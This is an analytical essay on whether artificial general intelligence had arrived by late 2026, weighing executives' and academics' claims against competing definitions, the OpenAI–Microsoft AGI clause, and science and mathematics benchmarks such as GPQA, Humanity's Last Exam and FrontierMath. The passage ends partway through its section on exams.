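# Has artificial general intelligence arrived? Judging the claim from scientific reasoning

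## What has been claimed, and what the terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with broad, human-level ability across cognitive tasks. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one job, as with IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess. Researchers have never agreed on how broad the ability must be or which humans to compare it with. The term used to be confined to technical papers, and its meaning has shifted since, as Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*.

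The systems at issue today are large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network that its developers train to predict text, and usually train further to reason, use software tools and follow instructions. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on LLMs. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers also test them on open problems, which are questions in mathematics or science with no published answer. Benchmark answers already exist and can leak into a model's training data, which cannot happen with a problem nobody has solved.

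An arrival claim is a statement that AGI already exists, while a forecast is a statement that it is coming. Headlines often blur the two. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia. That is a forecast, and it implies that AGI had not yet arrived by Legg's own standard. A forecast can't be checked until its date, but anyone can test an arrival claim now, on systems already in use, provided the speaker has explained what would count as AGI.

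### The claims, from 2023 to September 2026

One well-known claim that AGI has arrived predates every model now in dispute. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, a 2023 essay for the magazine Noema, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote of AGI that "the most important parts of it have already been achieved" by models such as ChatGPT and Claude. They predicted that people would one day recognise those models as "the first true examples of AGI", much as historians now treat the ENIAC of 1945 as the first general-purpose electronic computer despite its limits.

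Agüera y Arcas and Norvig based their claim on the models' breadth. The models could cover almost any topic, perform many kinds of task, work in dozens of languages and handle images as well as text. The two writers put particular weight on the models' ability to take on a new task from a description or a few examples in the prompt, without retraining. They set no threshold for general intelligence and argued that it calls for a "multidimensional scorecard" rather than a single yes or no, which is somewhat at odds with their title. They also granted that the models of 2023 invented court cases, made mistakes in simple arithmetic and were not fit to practise law or medicine, regardless of the exams they had passed. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, whose chatbot Bard was on their list of models.

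In February 2026 four academics at the University of California San Diego made the claim again, in a Comment that Nature had invited. A Comment is an argued opinion, not a research result. Eddy Keming Chen is a philosopher of science, Mikhail Belkin and Leon Bergen work on machine learning and linguistics, and David Danks works on data science, philosophy and policy. Johnson reports in the university's account of the piece that they concluded current LLMs already constitute AGI by reasonable standards. Chen states the claim conditionally: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

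Of those who claimed in 2026 that AGI had arrived, the four gave the most explicit definition. They ask for breadth, meaning ability across domains such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and for depth, meaning strong performance within each. They compare AI with an individual person, who need not be perfect or know everything. Their evidence is organized into three levels of increasing difficulty: adequate conversation, then olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving, then revolutionary discoveries. They hold that the best LLMs have passed the first two levels, and that the third is more than anybody asks of an ordinary human. They also reject speed, efficiency and profitability as criteria, because these may result from general intelligence but are not part of what it is. They are university faculty and were not speaking for a company with a model to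 sell.

The next claim judges AGI almost entirely by profit. Jensen Huang is chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that OpenAI and other developers use to train their models, so a belief that AGI has arrived is good for his business. In March 2026 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "I think we've achieved AGI" (Tom's Guide; date from *NVIDIA Says AGI Is Here*). According to R&D World, he had something modest in mind, in which an AI agent (a program that acts on its own towards a goal) creates an app that goes viral, is briefly worth a billion dollars and then "kind of dies away". TechSpot (2026) reports that he cited the popularity of agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source program, as support. He did not think such agents could build a lasting company, and said, "The odds of 100,000 of those agents building Nvidia is 0%." A system could therefore meet Huang's definition and still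 fall well short of what the San Diego academics describe.

In April, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, still placed AGI in the future. He said in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company's text models were "going to go to AGI", and R&D World quotes him that spring describing progress as "basically 70 to 80% there". He expected AGI within a couple of years, though its abilities would still be uneven across tasks.

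On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, and Brockman's position had moved. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he told reporters, as quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. He added that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He invited reporters to imagine the verdict of later years, put the creation of AGI at about this time, and said "it might be about this model", as Information Age reported in *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here* (2026). But he also left readers to decide for themselves whether Astra qualifies, according to the Washington Post's account of the briefing, cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026).

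Brockman was vaguer in a long interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said that OpenAI had once expected a point in time that everyone would agree was AGI, but that "it hasn't played out like that at all". He thought models would cross most people's threshold somewhere around the present: "maybe it was the previous model, maybe it's Astra, maybe it's the next model". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) cites this interview as the source of his firmer sentence, "I do think we're there", but that sentence comes from the press briefing and does not appear in the interview transcript.

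All of this was Brockman's personal view. Business Standard notes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. The company's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and it has elsewhere used the looser phrase "generally smarter than humans". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had reached AGI, Brockman replied that AGI was a concept tied to the company's mission, or even a spiritual one, according to a report that Siegler quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and at best an irrelevant marketing term, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. The term was also once part of OpenAI's agreement with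 Microsoft, but Brockman's interviewer at Stratechery said he thought it had finally been dropped. If he is right, an executive can now use the term more freely.

OpenAI sells access to Astra, so the evidence Brockman offered also promoted the product. He stressed computer use, meaning that the model operates ordinary software through the screen, filling in forms and working through spreadsheets, often faster than a person. OpenAI also published near-perfect scores on tests of mathematics, unfamiliar puzzles and breaking into software. In *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne*, the Swiss newspaper Blick summarized his argument as a practical one, that a single system now solves hard scientific problems and also does routine office work, through the same interfaces that people use. Blick added that he had presented no proof and that most of the performance figures came from OpenAI.

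Three days after the launch, on Sunday 6 September, Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". It was his second such declaration of the year, and this time he gave no definition. Free Press Journal reported that he based the claim on the pace of OpenAI's progress over four years and the scale of the hardware. He credited more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems with the training of Astra and promised 400,000 more processors. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an earlier version of the post, which Huang deleted, put the number at 300,000. Neither figure measures what the model can do. *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (The Next Web, 2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns on the same day.

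The AGI Society, a research body with its own conference and journal, reviewed the September statements by Brockman and Huang and found that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. This is the main problem with both statements, because a reader who accepts every fact they cited still cannot tell whether the conclusion follows.

### What followed in October and November

Brockman's statement was still drawing scrutiny a month later. On 8 October, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* discussed it alongside the news that OpenAI had abandoned the planned rollout of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. The executives who commented in November used a stronger term, superintelligence, which usually means ability far beyond the human level.

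On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Two days later Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and has his own AI business, wrote on X that superintelligence "has arrived" and welcomed his readers to the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI far surpasses people and technical change speeds up as a result. He named no model and gave no specific evidence in the post, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*, but he was replying to a comment about the Riemann hypothesis and had praised the proof the day before. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, replied that cars still cannot drive themselves in all conditions, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice.

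Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, which builds competing models, was more cautious and made a forecast. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI will likely become the greatest contributor to progress in nearly every field. He also made a claim about the present, that what still separates models from surpassing humanity everywhere is "no longer intelligence" but specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. By the end of the month, VentureBeat wrote in *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) that "the threshold has clearly been crossed", but conceded in the same sentence that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

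### Why science became the test case

The 2023 essay by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig barely mentions scientific reasoning. They could cite the models' breadth but had to concede that the models were weak at arithmetic. By late 2026, much of the argument that AGI has arrived rests on scientific reasoning, partly because the models have improved at it and partly because science has features that make success in it more persuasive evidence than, say, producing a well-formatted contract.

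The answers that scientific reasoning produces can be checked, most easily in mathematics, where a proof either holds or has a gap. Alpöge released his proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The file ran to 17 million lines, and the next day a group of independent mathematicians reported that several checking programs had found all the steps valid, as Understanding AI describes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Almost no other claim about an AI system's ability can be settled so firmly and quickly. Experts may disagree for years about the merit of a business plan, for example. Answers are also harder to check in the other sciences. Physicists are still discussing a proposed route to a quantum theory of gravity that a physicist developed with Astra in the same month, and in chemistry or biology someone has to run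 the experiment.

Science is also hard for people, who had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years. The mathematician Terence Tao explained in March 2026 that his field prizes such problems because a solution probably needs a new type of mathematics or a new link between areas. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, on another reason to take the result seriously. People had named this problem in advance as a warning sign, whereas with earlier successes one could suspect that AI was solving whichever famous problems happened to suit it. A week before the announcement, forecasters still didn't expect a proof until around 2035.

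Wang's reasoning is typical of how people get from success on hard problems to general intelligence. When OpenAI's model o3 began to solve the hardest questions of a well-known American mathematics competition in December 2024, he took it as a sign that everything was about to change, because those questions demand more intellect than most engineers or business people need at work. He reasoned that a model that can do the harder thing should also be able to do the easier things once someone supplies the context and the tools. This assumes that the harder a task is for humans, the more general intelligence it requires. LeCun challenges that assumption with his remark about teenage drivers, and Understanding AI raises the same doubt, suggesting that models might solve the toughest mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

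People also hope that AI will speed up discovery, which gives the question practical stakes that a chess victory never had. Brockman told Stratechery that he was drawn to AI by the prospect of a machine that could understand problems no person has solved. The same hope also influences investment. Alpöge's announcement came the day after Anthropic's stock market debut, and he acknowledged that people could view the timing cynically, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*.

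Scientific results are good evidence because they can be checked, but this also limits what they show. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Developers can automatically reward a model many times over on tasks with checkable answers, so progress should appear there first, and perhaps run well ahead of progress on tasks that nobody can score. The results also came from different systems. The Riemann proof came from work with Claude, while OpenAI's proposed solution to another famous problem, on the equations of fluid flow, came from an internal model more capable than Astra. Astra formalised and verified that solution. AGI Society cautions that Astra cannot necessarily do everything that several AI systems have done between them.

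## Fixing a definition before weighing the evidence

The September claims did not define artificial general intelligence. Defining it requires deciding what the test measures (finished tasks, paid work, speed of learning or something else), whom the system must match, how wide a range of tasks it must cover, and what score is enough. Each decision can change the answer from yes to no for the same system. A model that beats the average adult at algebra may fail if it has to match a professional mathematician. Even one that beats every professional at computer work may fail if the test includes physical tasks such as changing a bandage.

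Wording alone can greatly change experts' forecasts. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites survey results in which experts gave even odds that by 2047 unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They did not give even odds for the full automation of labour until 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so much of the 69-year gap probably comes from how the question was worded.

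The choice of comparison group has a similar effect. The average adult is easy to outperform in most academic subjects. A domain expert is harder to outperform, and no individual has ever matched all of humanity taken together. People can therefore disagree about whether AGI has arrived even when they accept the same test scores and have no factual dispute.

### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

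The most general definition available is also one that nobody can apply. In 2007 Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder whose forecast came up earlier, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They wrote it as a sum over every environment μ in a set E:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its intelligence. E contains every environment that a computer could simulate, from noughts and crosses to a stock market. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ, capped at 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits long gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program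 is twenty bits long gets a weight about a thousand times smaller.

No one can calculate Υ exactly, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no general method exists for finding K. To know that a program is the shortest, you would have to rule out every shorter program, but some of those run indefinitely, and you can't always tell whether they will ever produce the right output. K also depends on the programming language used to measure length, so changing the language changes the weights.

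Even a computable version would not settle whether AGI has arrived, because the formula ranks agents without specifying the value of Υ at which general intelligence begins or where a person would fall on the scale. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe designed a more practical related test, the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, which AGI Society includes in its survey of proposed tests. It puts agents into procedurally generated environments and can handle agents of different speeds and levels. That makes testing possible, but whoever designs the generator chooses the range of tasks.

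### OpenAI's test of paid work

OpenAI's Charter definition, outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, is closer to being testable. Business Standard splits it into two requirements, that a system can do many kinds of work and that it can do them without a person directing every action. To show that a system meets the definition, OpenAI would need a list of occupations, a way of weighting them (by wages, hours or number of workers) and a group of humans for comparison. It would then have to show that the system outperforms those humans in occupations that make up more than half of the weighted total. The Charter gives none of these details. It also doesn't exclude physical work, so nursing, farming and building all count.

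Astra's published scores cannot show that it outperforms workers, because they include no human scores for comparison. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scoring 72.6% compared with 65.7% and taking about 40 minutes per task compared with 75. On AutomationBench, which tests the automation of workflows with several steps, Astra scored 41.4%.

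OpenAI's GDPval test, published in September 2025, comes closer to the Charter's definition because it covers economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. The commentary *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, in the newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra in the launch announcement or the system card. It concedes that the omission doesn't disprove AGI and that a high score would not have proved it, since GDPval grades single tasks rather than the months of work a job involves.

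A deeper objection to any economic definition is that economic value is not a cognitive property. As Aguilera Briones points out, a system can displace a worker because it is cheap, and it can match human thinking in areas where there is no labour market. Supporters of economic definitions reply that most people care about AGI because of its effect on work. That justifies measuring the effect, but it is a weak reason to treat the measurement as a finding about intelligence.

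### DeepMind's levels and its cognitive framework

*Levels of AGI*, first published in 2023 by Legg and other researchers at Google DeepMind, rates systems separately on performance (how well they do) and generality (how many kinds of task they do well) instead of setting a single threshold. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. "Competent" means at least the median of skilled adults, "Expert" at least the 90th percentile and "Virtuoso" at least the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. To qualify as general, a system has to reach its level across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Autonomy has its own scale, so a system could be highly capable and still work only when prompted.

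The DeepMind team rated the leading chatbots of the time as Emerging AGI and found no public system at Competent AGI, the level that best fits what people had usually meant by AGI. Anyone who says that AGI has arrived could use this scheme to state which level they mean. However, the team didn't provide a ready set of tests. They described what a good set of benchmarks would have to include and left building it for later.

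DeepMind took a step towards such a battery in March 2026 with a cognitive framework that divides general intelligence into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Evaluators would test a system on each faculty, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults, and see where the system falls in the human distribution. The result is a ten-part profile, so somebody still has to decide how much weakness in any one faculty is acceptable.

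### Ten abilities and the choice of average

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors proposed a psychometric definition of AGI: an AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range and the quality of its thinking. They based the range of tasks on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities that psychologists developed over decades of testing. They took ten abilities from it, each worth 10% of the total score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. A score of 100% counts as AGI.

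GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Later models have replaced both, but the breakdown of GPT-5's score is still instructive. It got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero in long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information from one occasion to the next.

The method of averaging can greatly change a system's overall score. Suppose a system has full marks on nine equally weighted abilities and zero on the tenth. The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by ten, which gives 900/10, or 90%. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, which gives zero because one of the scores is zero. If the weak ability improves to 1%, the geometric mean rises to about 63%, and at 10% it reaches about 79%. The arithmetic mean rises only from 90% to 91% as the weak ability goes from zero to 10%. GPT-5's 57% would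 also have become zero under a geometric mean because of its memory score.

A claimant who uses an average is therefore taking a position on whether strength in one ability can make up for the absence of another. With an arithmetic mean it can, so a system that learns nothing from one day to the next could still reach a pass mark of 90%. With a geometric mean, a zero in any ability makes the overall score zero, which seems right for memory but wrong for hearing. A deaf mathematician would score zero on auditory processing, but people don't conclude from this that she lacks general intelligence. Neither average is correct in itself. Setting a minimum score for each ability that the definition treats as essential would make the claimant's position clearer, because the claimant would have to name those abilities.

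### One claim under six definitions

Aguilera Briones turned this kind of comparison into a procedure. He grades definitions on five criteria, each low, partial or high:

- whether competent judges could apply the definition as a test and agree on the result;
- whether it requires breadth across different domains, fixed before anyone has seen the system's results;
- whether it states if the system must set its own goals or may simply respond to prompts;
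- whether it specifies the standard or comparison group;
- whether the rule keeps the same meaning over time.

He also checks who wrote each definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rule. He gives this part no grade, reasoning that a financial interest does not make a definition false. He does not combine his findings into a total score.

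He then tested a typical claim from 2023 to 2025 that AGI has arrived, which he put together himself from the public debate. The claim is that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The verdicts rest on sources from 2024 and 2025.

| Type of definition | Testable | Breadth | Autonomy stated | Comparison stated | Stable | Verdict on the claim |
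|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Can pass, if one accepts the chosen tasks as broad enough |
| Economic substitution | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided without evidence on the replacement of labour |
| Levels of capability | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | Emerging, below Competent AGI |
| Psychometric parity | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | Does not pass |
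| Efficiency in learning new skills | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | Does not pass |
| Deflationary (no threshold possible) | Low | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a | Declines to give a yes or no |

Both the arrival claim and the psychometric definition use a well-educated adult as the standard. The claim can succeed if one counts the individual tasks on which a system beats this adult. But if the system has to match the adult's whole profile of abilities, the claim failed in 2025 because systems fell short on memory. An advocate can therefore cite a standard that sounds demanding and apply it leniently, perhaps without noticing.

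The grades deserve less confidence. Aguilera Briones devised the criteria, chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and he acknowledges that nobody has checked whether other judges would agree with him. Some of the evidence is also dated. The verdict on François Chollet's definition, learning efficiency, rested on a best competition score of 24% in 2025 on puzzles that people find easy, and models have since done far better on a newer version. The memory problem may have persisted. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, two analysts at the research firm Forrester classify Astra as an early form of competent AGI but acknowledge that the learning they observed was limited to a single session. They also describe its collaboration as unreliable and assume close supervision.

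### Is AGI undefined without a list of tasks?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes a stronger claim, that an unqualified statement about the existence of AGI is undefined rather than false. In his notation the statement has to read AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), where A is the system and T is a family of tasks. The symbol μ, which was an environment in Legg and Hutter's formula, is here a distribution that fixes how often each task comes up. Π is a measure of performance, and B is a budget of computing, memory, practice, time and tool use. Without T, μ, Π and B, on his account, the statement has no truth value, just as "Paris is on the left" has none until someone says where the speaker is standing.

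The choice of μ can change a system's average success rate even when its abilities stay the same. A system that succeeds at 95% of written problems and 5% of household chores averages 86% if nine tasks in ten are written problems, but 14% if nine in ten are chores.

Majumdar uses this framework to criticize the usual one-sentence definitions. "Human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools. Humans are not general in any formal sense either, since they fail at large-scale arithmetic and do well at what their surroundings have prepared them for. "Able to solve any problem" is impossible if it includes problems that no algorithm can solve, such as deciding for every program whether it will eventually stop. If those problems are excluded, the definition depends entirely on which problems remain.

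He seems right that generality is always relative to some range of tasks. In Legg and Hutter's formula, for example, the weights amount to a choice of μ. His conclusion that generality is therefore undefined is less convincing. When someone says that water boils at 100°C without mentioning air pressure, listeners fill it in. People who discuss AGI also share a rough default, something like the mental tasks that educated adults do. That is enough to settle clear cases without an exact μ, such as that Deep Blue was not AGI. The missing details matter for a system like Astra because it is close enough to many proposed thresholds that reasonable choices of μ give different answers.

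Majumdar also argues that tiny changes in the mix of tasks can destroy the property by shifting weight towards "cliff sets", groups of tasks on which performance collapses. The strength of this argument depends on how the change is measured. He uses two measures. The first, total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of tasks. If scores run from 0 to 1, a shift of 0.02 on this measure can change the average score by at most 0.02, so a system that clears its pass mark by 0.05 will still pass. The second, Wasserstein distance, measures how far the tasks themselves must move to turn one distribution into the other. Slightly rewording every question can be a small move on this measure, yet it could in principle ruin the score. Researchers can check for this directly by rewording the questions and running the test again.

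His remaining argument uses Rice's theorem, a result in computer science about what one program can determine about the behaviour of others. He concludes that no computable procedure can certify AGI without ever making a mistake or missing a case, and that a system cannot reliably certify itself. This rules out a perfect certificate that works for every possible program, but evaluators can still test a particular system. If they draw a thousand tasks at random from a stated distribution, they can estimate its success rate to within about three percentage points, and examiners judge people on much smaller samples.

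### Astra beside the proposed tests

In September 2026, AGI Society compared Astra's published results with the tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed. It found no generally accepted empirical test. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, told Information Age that there may never be a single accepted test, because of the "general" in the name.

The comparison separates what Astra has done from what other systems have done. Two of the proposed tests are Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to converse like a human, and the Lovelace Test, in which it has to create something its designers cannot explain from its design. For both, AGI Society cites evidence from earlier GPT models but no run with Astra itself. Diario TI reports that the review also distinguishes estimates from direct evaluations and marks the abilities for which it found no comparable test. AGI Society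 concluded that the published evidence does not yet support the claim that Astra has reached AGI.

Several older proposals require far more than a conversation. In the coffee test, proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The Robot Student Test requires it to take university courses alongside people and earn a degree, and Nilsson's employment test requires it to do the jobs that employers pay humans to do. AGI Society lists evaluations of Astra in reasoning, computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work, none of which would require a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar house.

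Tests that nobody has run don't count as failures for Astra, but they do weaken a claim that it is general, because the claim then includes abilities that no one has examined. Some of the proposed tests are also doubtful as requirements. A person who cannot use their hands would fail the coffee test, and anyone who defines AGI by cognitive tasks can reasonably leave it out, provided they say so.

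The comparison also includes ten tasks from a bet between Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of LLMs, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. They agreed on the tasks at the end of 2024, with a deadline at the end of 2027. In shortened form, an AI would have to:

1. watch a new mainstream film, follow its plot and humour, and summarize it without inventing anything;
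2. read a new novel and reliably answer questions about character and motive that go beyond the literal text;
3. write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious fabrications;
4. learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it;
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
6. produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or from work with a non-expert;
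7. write books of Pulitzer quality with little or no human involvement;
8. write screenplays of Oscar quality on the same terms;
9. make Nobel-level scientific discoveries on the same terms;
10. turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus and Brundage treated success on at least eight of the ten tasks as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI, and Marcus pointed to these criteria when he answered Huang in September. The list has a clear pass mark and covers a wide range of tasks, but it is less clear whom the system is being compared with. Tasks seven to nine require prize-winning work, and a system that managed all the others would still need to pass at least one of them. Hardly any individual human could do eight of the ten. Passing would therefore be impressive evidence that AGI has arrived, but a system that failed might still match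 an ordinary person. Tasks seven to nine also depend on judgement, since a jury has to decide what counts as Nobel-level and how much human help is "little".

### Who is moving the goalposts?

Each side accuses the other of changing the standard to suit its conclusion. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make this charge against those who say that AGI is here. They argue that the term originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that this meaning stayed broadly stable for years. In their account, advocates then replaced it with success on benchmarks or at a large share of paid work, as commercial incentives grew. They see no evidence that any system has met the original standard.

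This is partly true. OpenAI's Charter still contains its 2018 definition, and Brockman did not apply it when he said he thought we had reached AGI. But the historical argument is overstated. Aguilera Briones notes that a survey two decades ago had collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors cite Legg and Hutter's as the standard account, but it sets no threshold for a system to reach. Early researchers clearly valued flexibility but did not specify how much was enough.

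The opposite complaint is that sceptics make the test harder whenever a machine passes it. If a system can already do most of an educated adult's paid work, an advocate may ask why it should also need human-like memory or a talent for contrived puzzles. Aguilera Briones takes this objection seriously, but he reads it as an argument for a particular definition, which its proponent should make openly. I would add that the dispute tends to blur two reasons for adopting a harder test, which are that critics dislike the result of the old one or that the old one turned out to measure something else.

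His criterion of stability applies to both sides. A change is legitimate if its author announces it before the results are in, gives reasons, and leaves the verdict under the old rule standing. Chollet's group published a harder set of puzzles under a new version number, so nobody had to withdraw a score on the earlier set, although scores on the two sets are not directly comparable. The Marcus–Brundage list also does well, because neither man can now add to its ten tasks. Brockman's September statement does badly, because he set no threshold in advance and, in a passage Siegler quotes, described AGI to reporters as a "gray, fuzzy thing". A critic who answers every result with a new requirement also does badly.

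### The panel that was meant to decide

Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once depended on the definition of AGI. Its first investment, in 2019, covered only pre-AGI technology, so Microsoft would lose those rights once AGI existed. The Charter's wording was too vague for such a contract. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a December 2024 report by The Information that the companies had agreed on a financial test. AGI would count as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. OpenAI might meet that test with a very profitable narrow product, but would not meet it by giving away a generally intelligent system.

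In October 2025 the companies agreed that OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration (Microsoft, 2025). The panel's verification would have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft and, if it came before 2030, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. Until AGI, Microsoft was to keep its exclusive rights, and its Azure cloud was to be the only one offering OpenAI's programming interface. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 in any case, including models that came after AGI.

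This was an improvement on letting OpenAI decide alone, but it was still far from a public standard. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* noted that the companies had not published a clear definition of AGI or criteria for the panel, or indicated who would sit on it. In February 2026 the companies said jointly that the contractual definition and the process for applying it were unchanged, but they still did not publish the definition.

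Two months later, on 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced amended terms. Its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may sell its products through any cloud provider. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reported that the companies had scrapped the AGI clause, and quoted a person familiar with Microsoft's position who said it had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty". OpenAI also told the newspaper that it was winding down the transfer of its most advanced research, except for what Microsoft needs to sell products.

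As far as the public terms show, the clause is therefore no longer in force. Each consequence that depended on AGI now has a fixed date, has already taken effect or is being phased out. According to the report that Siegler quotes, Brockman confirmed in September that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger. OpenAI's announcement does not mention the panel, and Aguilera Briones notes that it is unclear from the public documents whether the panel keeps any function. There is no public record of the panel ever ruling on a model.

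## Reading scores on science and mathematics exams

People who say AGI has arrived often cite scores on science and mathematics exams, most often GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath Tier 4. A percentage on any of them is hard to interpret without knowing who wrote the questions, how the answers are marked, how well people do on the same questions and who ran the test.

### How the three exams work

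Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the 448 four-option questions in GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), and tried to make them too hard for skilled non-specialists with a search engine. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from other fields got 34% right, spending an average of more than 30 minutes per question with unrestricted web access. People who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field got 65%, or 74% after discounting questions they later judged to be flawed. GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 questions that both expert testers answered correctly and most non-specialists got wrong.

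A sample question in Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, a public software version of the exam, describes two quantum states that last 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. It asks which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell them apart. The shorter a state lasts, the more uncertain its energy is, and for the first state the uncertainty is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts. Only one option, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, is larger. The model replies with a single letter, and its score is the share of questions it answers correctly.

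Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) covers far more subjects. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected questions from about 1,000 experts, published 2,500 of them and kept others private. Examples include translating ancient Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone and stating how many paired tendons a particular hummingbird bone supports (University of Sydney, 2026). About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice. The rest need a short exact answer, and a second AI model checks whether it matches the official one. The organizers rejected any question that leading models could answer at the time, which partly explains the low initial scores.

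No reliable human score exists for HLE. *ReThinker* (2026) gives human experts a score above 90%, but that could only apply to people answering questions in their own specialities, because the exam covers more than 100 disciplines and nobody has mastered them all. The figure is also hard to reconcile with a review by the exam's own team, in which experts disagreed with about 15% of the official answers.

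FrontierMath comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that measures AI progress. Its first three tiers range from undergraduate problems to problems for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. In May 2025, Epoch flew thirty people to Berkeley to write Tier 4, including the physicist and mathematician Yang-Hui He. He (2026) recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* that the organizers wanted problems that a professional mathematician might work on or give to a very gifted student. Each problem had to have a single exact answer, usually a number too long to guess.

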